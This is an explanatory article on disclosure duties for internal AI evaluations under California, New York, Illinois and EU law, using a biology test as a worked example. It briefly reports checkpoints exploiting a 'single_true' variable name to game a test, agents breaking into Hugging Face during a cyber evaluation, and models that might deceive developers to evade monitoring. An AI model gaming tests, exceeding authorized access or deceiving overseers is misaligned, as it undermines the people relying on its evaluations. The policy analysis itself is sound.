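# Reporting Internal AI Evaluations to Regulators: Disclosure Duties, Redaction and Pre-registration

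## What developers test internally and who sees the results

An internal evaluation is a test that an AI developer runs, or pays someone else to run, on its own model. It may measure what the model can do, how it behaves, or whether its safeguards hold. Frontier developers (companies that train models above a legal threshold of computing power, which is 10^26 operations in California's SB 53) use the results to decide how tightly to guard a model and who can access it. They publish some results in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its tests and safeguards, but most of the record stays inside the company. Governments already receive some of it under SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Legislators, companies and researchers disagree about how much more regulators should receive.

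The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3 with the model, give a fair idea of the range. OpenAI tested whether Astra refuses harmful requests, whether attackers can get around a refusal (a "jailbreak"), whether instructions planted in a web page can hijack the model, whether it stays within the scope of its task, and whether people can monitor it by reading its written reasoning. It also tested for capabilities that could do severe harm: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and research that speeds up AI development itself. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework governs this second group of tests and is the company's frontier AI framework, its published document on how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk.

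### One biology test, step by step

One of Astra's tests is meant to assess whether the model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Nobody can safely test that directly, so OpenAI tests something close to it. OpenAI hypothesizes that novices get stuck largely in the laboratory because they lack tacit knowledge, the tricks and fixes that practitioners know but that aren't in papers. OpenAI and the firm Gryphon Scientific wrote 60 four-option multiple-choice questions covering five stages of making a biological threat. OpenAI has never published the questions, so the answers are unlikely to have been in Astra's training data.

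Someone then has to choose which version of the model to test. A checkpoint is a snapshot of a model at one moment in its training, and a developer can put different safeguards around the same checkpoint. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September release covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively. A pre-mitigation evaluation tests a model without its safeguards, and a post-mitigation evaluation tests the same model with them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on pre-deployment tests, an early attempt by an industry association to standardize the vocabulary, calls much the same pair "maximal capability" and "safeguard" evaluations. Roughly, the pre-mitigation score measures what someone who stole the model could get out of it, and the post-mitigation score measures what an ordinary customer could.

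Variants of the same model can refuse all dangerous requests or none, depending on their safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, describes asking several variants of one OpenAI checkpoint for help evading the screening of DNA orders. With full production safeguards, the model refused every request. With the biological classifiers off (separate filters that block dangerous exchanges), it refused 2.1% of them, and a variant with no biological safeguards refused none. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the classifiers. A statement that GPT-6.2 Astra refuses such requests therefore means little unless it specifies which variant was tested and when.

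The next step is elicitation, the effort to get the model's best performance on a test. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which Britain's AI Security Institute wrote before it took that name in February 2025, lists the institute's methods: rewording prompts, adjusting settings, fine-tuning the model on similar tasks, breaking its safeguards, and "scaffolding", which is software that gives the model tools or queries it repeatedly. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. In one cyber test, OpenAI gave Astra internet access and up to 64 subagents to attack a web browser. Astra produced its first working exploit after 29 hours, so a test with a one-day limit would have recorded a failure. OpenAI therefore treats its scores as a lower bound on what the model can do.

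A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets and how they are combined. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task independently on each attempt. It scores 20% on average if a single attempt counts, 67% if any success in five attempts counts (1 − 0.8^5), and about 6% if it must succeed in at least three of the five. OpenAI's text on the Astra biology test doesn't give the number of attempts. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), a press account of a later OpenAI model, reports that OpenAI took the most frequent answer from 32 attempts. The article almost certainly describes the same test, since the partner, the threshold and Astra's score all match.

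Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly (63.33%), below OpenAI's threshold of 80%, a baseline taken from the most common expert answer to each question. But Astra refused many of the questions. To avoid underestimating the model, OpenAI also reports a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, which is 54 of 60 (90.00%). OpenAI writes that "once we account for refusals it scores above the threshold".

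That 80% is only an indicative mark on one test. OpenAI has to decide whether Astra reaches a risk threshold, a capability level at which the company has said it will treat a model as more dangerous. That threshold, "High", means the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. Astra passed the indicative mark on three of the four tests for that level. OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution and said that laboratory studies might still change the conclusion.

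Scores can depend heavily on how refusals are counted. On October 30 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model with the same weights (the parameters set in training) as Astra and a looser limit on what it will answer. It scored 78.3% (47 questions) on the raw count and 85.0% (51 questions) with refusals counted as correct, Infobae reports. If the two models were tested with comparable settings, these weights can answer somewhere between 47 and 51 of the questions, a range that includes the 80% mark of 48. Astra's own range, 38 to 54, is far too wide to show how close the result was to that mark. The High rating holds either way, because Astra beat the marks on two other tests without any adjustment. SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out of the count. Astra therefore has three published scores on SecureBio's virology questions: 55.78% with refusals counted as wrong, 63.11% with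 refusals counted as right, and 57.8% with refusals left out, the last from a pre-release checkpoint.

### From the logs to the system card

The model answered each of the 60 questions 32 times, producing 1,920 answers. The raw log contains all of them, along with the prompts, the settings and any reasoning the testers recorded. Keeping only the most frequent answer to each question leaves 60, and the published result is two percentages. Readers cannot tell from those percentages whether the wrong answers cluster in one of the five stages, whether the model missed questions consistently or its answers varied between attempts, or whether OpenAI's refusal detector flagged the right responses.

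Much of this loss is harmless, since few people would want to read all 1,920 answers. But testers use the logs to find out when a test is broken. In another of the biology tests, the model had to pick out the proteins that bind to a target from sets of five candidates, without being told how many in each set did. OpenAI found from the transcripts, and could not have found from the scores, that some interim checkpoints had worked out that there was exactly one, because a variable name in the test environment included "single_true". Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but in one task it failed with the flaw OpenAI had given it and got in through another published flaw that it recalled.

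Published results can also omit test settings. On October 30, according to Infobae, OpenAI lowered one of SecureBio's results in the Astra card from 61.6% to 59.2% because web search had been on in the original run but off for the comparison models.

Developers normally write an internal report for the people who decide on safeguards and release. It can include the checkpoint comparisons, doubts about a test and hazardous details that the public system card leaves out, but it omits most of the individual transcripts in the logs. The closest public equivalent is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which has headings on the scope of redaction, unreleased models, and the review before internal deployment.

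| Layer | What it typically holds | Who typically sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logs | Every prompt, setting, tool call and answer, for every attempt | The staff who run the test |
| Internal report | Scores by version, doubts about the test, a recommendation | Safety staff and leadership; sometimes a regulator or outside evaluator |
| System card | Headline scores, thresholds, the conclusion | Everyone |

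Management decides who inside the company can see which results. Outside evaluators depend on what the developer gives them, often short-term access to the model itself. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. SecureBio chose its own methods, so its report is a second record alongside OpenAI's. Regulators see what the law entitles them to or what a company volunteers. A government body may also test models by agreement, as AISI does, though AISI wrote in its early account that the science was too young for outside tests to certify a model as safe.

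The public gets the system card, which goes out of date because a card published at launch can't include later changes in how the model responds. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) grew out of the finding that the same model, given the same prompts, can respond differently on different days. SecureBio now repeats its refusal test regularly, and in early November one Anthropic model's score for answering benign biology questions rose from about 37% to 57%.

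### Models that stay inside the company

A system card accompanies a release, so a model that is never released may never have one. Internal use means a developer's use of a model within the company, either before releasing it or without ever releasing it. Staff can use such a model for months to write code or run experiments, and the developer can keep its tests of the model entirely private.

Astra's test results were public before its release only because OpenAI chose to disclose them. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI posted on August 7 while the model was still unreleased, announced that tests over the previous few days had left the company unable to rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its framework. A model at that level can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human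 help. In a later update, OpenAI promised further details of its testing in the system card at launch, and it published the card four weeks after the first announcement. If OpenAI had kept quiet in August and then cancelled the release, outsiders might have learned nothing.

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by the evaluation group METR in January 2025, describes three ways an unreleased model could cause harm: thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, and it could pursue unintended goals while the company uses it for its own work. Testing just before public release comes too late for all three if internal use has already begun. METR recommended that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use and disclose how they manage the risks of nonpublic models, though it accepted that developers need not share everything.

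Practice has moved some way towards this. OpenAI now requires models of Astra's class to pass alignment tests before internal use, and both the Astra card and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) have a section on internal deployment. But developers still publish these sections when they release a model, and the released model may not be their strongest. The commentator thezvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic numbers its internal models and that Mythos 5.2 is a variant of "Model 3". thezvi adds that METR had tested an earlier version of Model 3 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. By then, Anthropic was already using a Model 4 internally.

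### Evaluation results and incidents

An evaluation result measures what a model can do, or tends to do, under test conditions. An incident is an event, such as somebody stealing a model's weights, or a model doing damage or escaping its controls. Laws define incidents differently, but a duty to report them does not by itself cover test results. Astra's 63.33% result caused no harm, so a regulator that receives only incident reports would not learn of it.

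The same test can produce both a result and an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation, as METR reported the following month. The agents' score is a result and the break-in is an incident. A case from Astra's own cyber testing is harder to classify. The model found and used two previously unknown flaws in real software, and OpenAI began disclosing them to the software's maintainers. Although the model had attacked nobody outside the test, people outside the company urgently needed to know about the flaws.

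### Three remedies

A reporting duty is a legal obligation to give specified evaluation results to a regulator. It addresses the gap between what a company knows about its model and what the government knows. For the biology test, the duty could require both scores, the 32-attempt rule and the logs, and it could apply even to a model the company never releases. How much the regulator learns depends on how much the duty covers beyond the system card, which is public.

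Redaction removes specified information from one version of a report, while a complete copy stays on file or goes to a narrower audience. This allows a regulator to hold details that would be unsafe to publish. OpenAI, for example, withheld product names, configurations and exploit mechanics from its account of the browser attack because the flaws might not have been fixed yet. Another Frontier Model Forum *Issue Brief*, on early best practices, adds that published test questions can leak into the training data of later models and spoil the test, and suggests publishing only some of the questions. Companies also want to protect trade secrets, which are valuable because competitors do not have them and which their owners take reasonable steps to keep secret.

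Pre-registration means depositing a time-stamped plan for a test, including its analysis and decision rule, before anyone runs the test. It addresses selective reporting, in which a developer chooses which tests, runs or analyses to report after seeing the results. A regulator could read the full report and still not know that the developer had left out a test or chosen the pass mark after seeing the scores. For the biology test, a registered plan would have fixed the checkpoint, the 60 questions, the 32 attempts, the 80% mark and the treatment of refusals in advance. Anyone with access to the plan could then check whether OpenAI had followed it.

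## Reporting duties already in force

As of December 2026, frontier developers have to report on their internal evaluations under California's SB 53 and under the European Union's AI Act with its code of practice. New York and Illinois have passed laws modelled on California's that take effect on January 1, 2027. The state laws require summaries and leave the choice of tests to the developer. The European code requires much more detail, but only from companies that signed it. The United States briefly had a federal reporting duty but no longer does.

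### The federal duty of 2023

President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defense. Under the order, companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the federal government about their training plans, who held the model's weights, and how they protected them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model or try to draw dangerous behavior out of it. The order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidance for these tests. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any red-team tests they had done on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events,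 and a model's ability to copy itself.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required companies to report each quarter whether they had carried out a training run above the threshold or planned one in the next six months. Companies would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions, including questions about red-team results. Commerce had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025. Mondaq's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Law Update* treats the revocation as the start of a broader turn to deregulation.

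The order covered test results themselves, while the state laws that followed require only summaries. It also covered plans for future training, but it did not require companies to publish anything. The Trump administration has since set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers. Bills in Congress would restore a federal reporting duty.

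### Who California's law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), signed on September 29, 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can cross the threshold by training an older model further. Mondaq reports that "only a handful" of models have crossed it so far and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

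Nearly all of the act's provisions on testing apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose gross revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded startup below that threshold could therefore train one of the most capable models in the world and have to publish little more than the model's release date and intended uses.

The reports also cover only "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a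 human did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

Astra's biology test fits this definition easily. OpenAI's tests of whether Astra can speed up AI research are harder to classify, because faster research is not a listed harm and would count only as a step towards one. The act also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A developer might rely on that exception for a model that merely repeats textbook biology, but would have more trouble doing so for one that scores well on tacit laboratory knowledge.

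### California's transparency report

Before it deploys a new frontier model, or at the same time, a developer has to publish a transparency report on its website. The basic report has seven items: the developer's web address, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages, the kinds of output, the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer has to add summaries of four more things:

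- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its own frontier AI framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- the other steps it took to follow the framework for that model.

A system card that contains all this is enough.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it sets risk thresholds, assesses whether a model has reached them, uses outside evaluators, and reviews the results before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. The developer must comply with its framework, but the law doesn't specify any tests it must run. If OpenAI's framework commits the company to test for biological capabilities, OpenAI has to run such tests and summarize what it found. If its staff test for something the framework doesn't cover, the company doesn't have to disclose the result. It can also change the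 framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

The act does not define "assessment" or "summary" either, and an assessment usually draws on several tests. OpenAI, for example, used four biology tests for its High threshold and then judged the results together. A developer could arguably comply by summarizing its overall judgement without giving the score on any one test. OpenAI's Astra card goes well beyond that by giving both raw and refusal-adjusted scores, a fuller disclosure that the act encourages but does not require.

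The transparency report also gives officials no advance notice. The developer can wait until release to post it on a website, where the state can read it at the same time as everyone else. The definition of deployment excludes giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so SecureBio's early access to GPT-6.2 Astra would not have triggered a report by itself.

Developers also have some say over when an updated model needs a new report. The act requires one for a "substantially modified" version, but each developer's framework describes how it decides what counts as substantial. Someone worried about biological misuse would probably call GPT-Rosalind-6's looser limit on answers a substantial change from Astra, but a company that looks only at the weights might not.

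### Summaries of internal-use assessments

SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report for a model used only inside the company, so it has a separate duty for internal use. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of "any assessment" it makes of the catastrophic risks from using its own frontier models internally. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives the office in writing.

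An earlier draft would have made these assessments public. In late August 2025, Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) outlined the bill and listed the subdivision as "Internal use assessment publication". When the governor signed the bill a month later, the subdivision instead required a summary to be sent to the Office of Emergency Services. The final act also provides a confidential channel for sending the summaries, limits access to officials who need to know, and exempts the summaries from California's public records law. In its findings, the California Legislature explained that the assessments may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

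Keeping some details from the public is sensible, because a developer can then tell an agency in confidence about weaknesses in its controls that would be unsafe to publish. But the act lets the developer decide how much goes into the required summary, so the confidential version need not be any fuller than a public one would have been.

The act also gives the office little power to act on the summary. The office must review reports of critical safety incidents, but the act sets no matching duty for internal-use summaries. The act lets the office pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries. The office's annual public report, due from January 1, 2027, covers incidents. The act has no procedure for the office to request the assessment behind a summary or the logs.

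The phrase "any assessment" allows a developer to make no assessment and have nothing to summarize. The framework partly closes this gap, because it must describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A developer violates the act if it promises regular assessments and then skips them, but it can still promise very little and so have less to report.

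A quarterly summary may also arrive only after a model is released. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after warning that it might have Critical cyber capability, so both the warning and the release could fall between two summaries. Quarterly summaries are much more useful for a model that a company uses internally for a year.

Incident reports cover only a small part of what the summaries miss. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But most of the definition covers only events that have already caused death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Even then, deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count. The exclusion makes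 sense, since otherwise a company would have to file an incident report every time such a test elicited deception. But it also means that a company's best evidence of deceptive behaviour may reach the state only through a summary, if at all.

### False statements and penalties in California

SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

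This is the closest the act comes to a rule against selective reporting. Suppose OpenAI had published only Astra's raw score on the biology test, noted that it was below the mark, and concluded that the model posed little risk, while knowing that the refusal-adjusted score was above the mark. California's attorney general could argue that the statement was misleading even though the number was accurate. A developer that ran five tests and published only the most reassuring result might face the same argument. But the attorney general would first have to learn of the other four tests, and SB 53 gives the state no routine way to do so. The provision also does not apply when a developer says nothing about a test and the omission does not make its other statements misleading.

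Employees are one possible source. The act protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has violated it and they tell the attorney general or a federal authority. A tester who knows that a published summary omits a bad result is therefore better placed than any official to report it.

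A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a banned statement, fails to report an incident or does not follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue, so the penalty probably matters less than the publicity. The penalty clause names only large developers, although the basic transparency report and part of the ban on false statements apply to smaller ones too. Critics have already alleged breaches of the act.

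### The European Union's law and code

The EU sets reporting duties in the AI Act, which is binding law. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out in detail how a company can comply with the Act.

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 operations. This is a tenth of the American threshold, so the EU covers more models, as Mondaq points out in comparing the Act with the Illinois law. The company that places the model on the EU market, called the provider, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will, wherever the company is based. These duties began on August 2, 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

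Unlike SB 53, the Act directly requires evaluation. A provider must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (the EU's term for much of what red teams do), and assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must also keep technical documentation that describes its evaluation strategy in detail and includes the results. The provider does not routinely send this documentation to anyone, but hands it over when the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, asks.

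Companies that signed the code's Safety and Security chapter promise to write a Safety and Security Model Report for each model with systemic risk and to give it to the AI Office by the time they place the model on the market. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign the code.

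### What a Model Report contains

In the Model Report, the company must, among other things, justify releasing the model. It has to explain in detail why it considers the systemic risks acceptable, what safety margins it allowed, and under what foreseeable conditions the justification would no longer hold. It also has to describe how it decided to release the model and whether outside evaluators influenced that decision. The chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The American state laws have no counterpart to the last risk.

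A signatory must also report the evidence for that argument, including all model evaluation results that are relevant to understanding the systemic risks. It must explain how it ran and scored each evaluation, what the tasks were, and how it elicited the model's performance. It must compare the scores with human baselines where these exist, and across model versions and test settings. It must also compare the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks from a fully elicited model, which is close to the distinction between post-mitigation and pre-mitigation evaluation.

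For Astra's biology test, that would mean telling the AI Office that OpenAI used 60 questions, how many attempts the model got, how OpenAI combined those attempts, where the 80% mark came from, and how OpenAI treated refusals. If another version of the model did better, the report would also need to include that comparison. California's law doesn't specifically require any of these details.

Under the code, the Model Report a company sends the AI Office must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random selection stops the company from picking its most flattering examples. The company must also include any transcript that materially affected its understanding of a risk. Five random samples might reveal that a test was badly designed, which a percentage can't, but five out of 1,920 answers would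 not be enough to recalculate Astra's score or measure how often the refusal detector made mistakes.

The Model Report must also include reports from independent outside evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality duties allow. If no such evaluator took part, the company must justify their absence. The AI Office receives the Model Report unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise, while the public may get only a summarized version.

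A company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It still has to provide an interim report by release, in which it justifies proceeding and explains how the model changes the wider risk landscape. The detailed test results can therefore arrive up to three weeks after customers start using the model. The code does not require the AI Office to approve the report before release.

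Signatories also have to keep the Model Report current, which makes it less likely to become outdated than a system card. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification no longer holds, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models. If a deliberate change to the model prompts the update, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. They must send the updated report to the AI Office within five business days of completing it.

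The company still decides, at least at first, which results are relevant. A completed test with an embarrassing result is plainly relevant if it bears on one of the four risks, but the code has no separate duty to list tests that the company abandoned or runs that it threw out as faulty. The reporting duty also depends on the company placing the model on the market. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then, so a model that stays in the laboratory might never get a Model Report. California's quarterly summaries do cover such models, though they contain little detail.

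### The Commission's powers since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these duties. Its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, and they cover much more than reports.

The Commission can require a provider to hand over the technical documentation or any other information it needs to check compliance. A formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may first seek the same information less formally, through a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the documents aren't sufficient, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access to the model, including source code, through an interface or other technical means.

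It can also require a company to reduce a risk and, ultimately, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines for intentional or negligent breaches go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These breaches include ignoring an information request or answering it incompletely, as well as breaking the Act's main duties.

These powers, which have no equivalent in California, matter most for selective reporting. If a company ran a test under several settings but gives only one score in its Model Report, the AI Office can ask for the others, and an incomplete answer is itself an offence. But the AI Office has no reason to ask about a test that the company never mentioned.

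A company that refuses to sign the code must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Commission warned in its July 2025 guidelines that such companies may receive more requests for information and access. The code is a recognized way of showing compliance, but signing it doesn't create a separate offence, because the fines are for breaches of the Act.

### New York's RAISE Act

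New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment containing its final text on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original article with one that closely follows California's law, with the same compute and revenue thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk and ban on false statements. The two laws also require nearly identical frameworks and transparency reports. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls them identical, but New York requires the framework to describe the developer's practices "in detail".

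An earlier draft in the New York State Senate would have required large developers to record the specific tests and results they used in any assessment, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. They would have had to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. The amended text has no such duty. A developer must keep, for five years, the unredacted version of anything it redacts, but this preserves only what the developer chose to write up.

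New York's law is somewhat stronger than California's on internal use. Developers send their summaries to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The default is again every three months, but the office must agree to any other schedule. The office may pass the summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. It can charge the large developers for its costs. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

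The rulemaking clause may matter more than any of this. The office can consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it determines they would promote safety and transparency. It could conceivably use that power to require individual test results or test plans without new legislation. Developers would probably contest a rule that went so far beyond summaries.

### Illinois SB 315

LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 to 5 and the House passed it by 110 to 0 a week later, on May 27, 2026. The governor signed it on July 6. Mondaq reports that OpenAI endorsed the bill and, on the day of the House vote, released a governance framework it had designed to fit all three state laws.

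The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* again requires a transparency report at deployment and a summary of internal-use assessments every three months. The state's emergency management agency receives these summaries and must approve any other schedule. Illinois adds a requirement that the assessment summaries in the transparency report be machine-readable. This would make developers easier to compare if they used the same tests and scoring, but the act does not require them to. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the maximum penalties match New York's.

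The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but developers don't have to publish a framework until January 1, 2028, when annual independent audits also begin. The transparency report has no separate start date, yet it has to summarize assessments that the developer conducted under its framework. A developer that already has a framework for California can use that one during 2027, but it is unclear what the summary would have to contain for a developer without one.

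New York and Illinois also bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers ownership, offices and contacts, and does not have to include any test results.

### Federal pressure on the state laws

A federal challenge could still invalidate the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome", and he threatened to withhold some grants from states that have them. According to Mondaq, the order did not suspend the state laws, which stay enforceable unless a court rules otherwise. By June 2026 the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating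 the Frontier* (2026), a comparison updated in late October, still covers all three laws as enacted legislation.

Congress could override them more directly. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract with a developer. The contract exception could matter as the government buys more from these companies, because a contract that forbids disclosing certain tests would take priority over the state's reporting duty.

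### What the laws require about each test

None of these laws requires a developer to register its plan for a particular test before running it. Published frameworks come closest, because they commit a company in advance to a general way of assessing risk. Under the EU code, they must also specify at which points in a model's life the company will run extra, lighter evaluations. A framework can still leave open the number of attempts, the treatment of refusals and the pass mark for a test, the choices that most affected Astra's results.

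In the table, an abandoned test is one that a developer started and dropped, or ran and then discarded as faulty.

| Law and status in December 2026 | Particular tests? | All results or summaries? | Failed or abandoned tests? | Advance plans? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53: in force since January 1, 2026 | No; the developer must follow its own framework | Summaries | No express duty | General framework only |
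| EU AI Act and code: duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 | No named tests, but state-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing | All relevant results from signatories of the code; documentation on request from every provider | No separate duty to list them; signatories must include relevant results | General framework with points for extra evaluations |
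| New York RAISE Act: takes effect January 1, 2027 | No; the developer must follow its own framework | Summaries; the state office may consider adding duties by rule | No express duty | General framework only |
| Illinois SB 315: takes effect January 1, 2027 | No; the developer must follow its own framework from 2028 | Summaries, machine-readable in the transparency report | No express duty | General framework only, from 2028 |

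## The case for reporting full results to a regulator

Under the state laws, officials receive only summaries, and under the European code, only companies that chose to sign it provide detailed results. Supporters of a full reporting duty want every frontier developer to give a regulator its scores, its methods, and the tests that found nothing. They point out that developers hold the evidence. OpenAI knew which versions of Astra it had tested, how hard its staff had tried to get the best out of each, and how each scored. Nobody outside the company could have worked that out by using the released model, which refuses many of the questions that matter.

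Governments also have to decide before any harm occurs. A government that waits for incident reports learns what a model can do only after someone has caused harm with it. Some decisions also can't be undone, because nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. They argue that well-documented results help governments avoid both too much and too little caution, and give other people time to prepare defences.

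Finally, a company that discloses results voluntarily can stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came close to saying this while the Senate was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety policies and gave researchers advanced access although no federal law required it. A company is most tempted to stop disclosing when its results are bad or a rival is about to release a model.

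McCaslin and colleagues point to companies in other industries that hid bad evidence. Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, and Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. These cases show that companies will hide bad results, but they are weak support for a reporting duty because drug makers and car makers already had to give test results to regulators. Since Volkswagen rigged the tests themselves, a duty to report the scores would only have given regulators false numbers.

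### Why one set of scores can mislead

The most detailed argument for the duty comes from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that a regulator needs to see tests of a model both with and without its safeguards, because either set alone can lead to the wrong decision.

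A regulator needs test results on both a model's dangerous knowledge and its safeguards. If it sees only that the model refuses dangerous requests, it can't tell what would happen if users found jailbreaks, customers fine-tuned the safeguards away, or thieves took the weights. Those failures matter little if the model has no dangerous knowledge. But if the model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the developer needs very good security and shouldn't publish the weights. If the regulator sees only that the model lacks dangerous knowledge, release looks fine, but nobody has checked whether the safeguards work. The developer may use the same safeguards on its next model, which might have that knowledge.

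Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models from 2024: OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used WMDP-Chem as a proxy. Its roughly 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions were meant to be close enough to dangerous knowledge to be informative but mild enough that models would answer them. The released models almost never refused, so their scores give a lower bound on their knowledge.

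To measure compliance, the team used GPT-4o to rewrite the questions as open-ended requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. They kept only the 39 requests that Llama Guard, a safety filter, classified as unsafe, and used another automated grader to judge whether each model had helped.

| Model | Accuracy on the chemistry questions | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
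| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

A regulator couldn't tell o1 from GPT-4o by accuracy scores alone, or o1 from Gemini 1.5 Pro by compliance rates alone. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a shorter version of the argument, applies illustrative limits of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance. GPT-4o exceeds both and would need better safeguards. o1 exceeds only the accuracy limit, so OpenAI could offer it through a controlled interface but would have to guard the weights. The other two models exceed neither and might be safe for wider access. If the accuracy limit were 80%, all four could be released, and GPT-4o's weak refusals would only be a warning about its successors.

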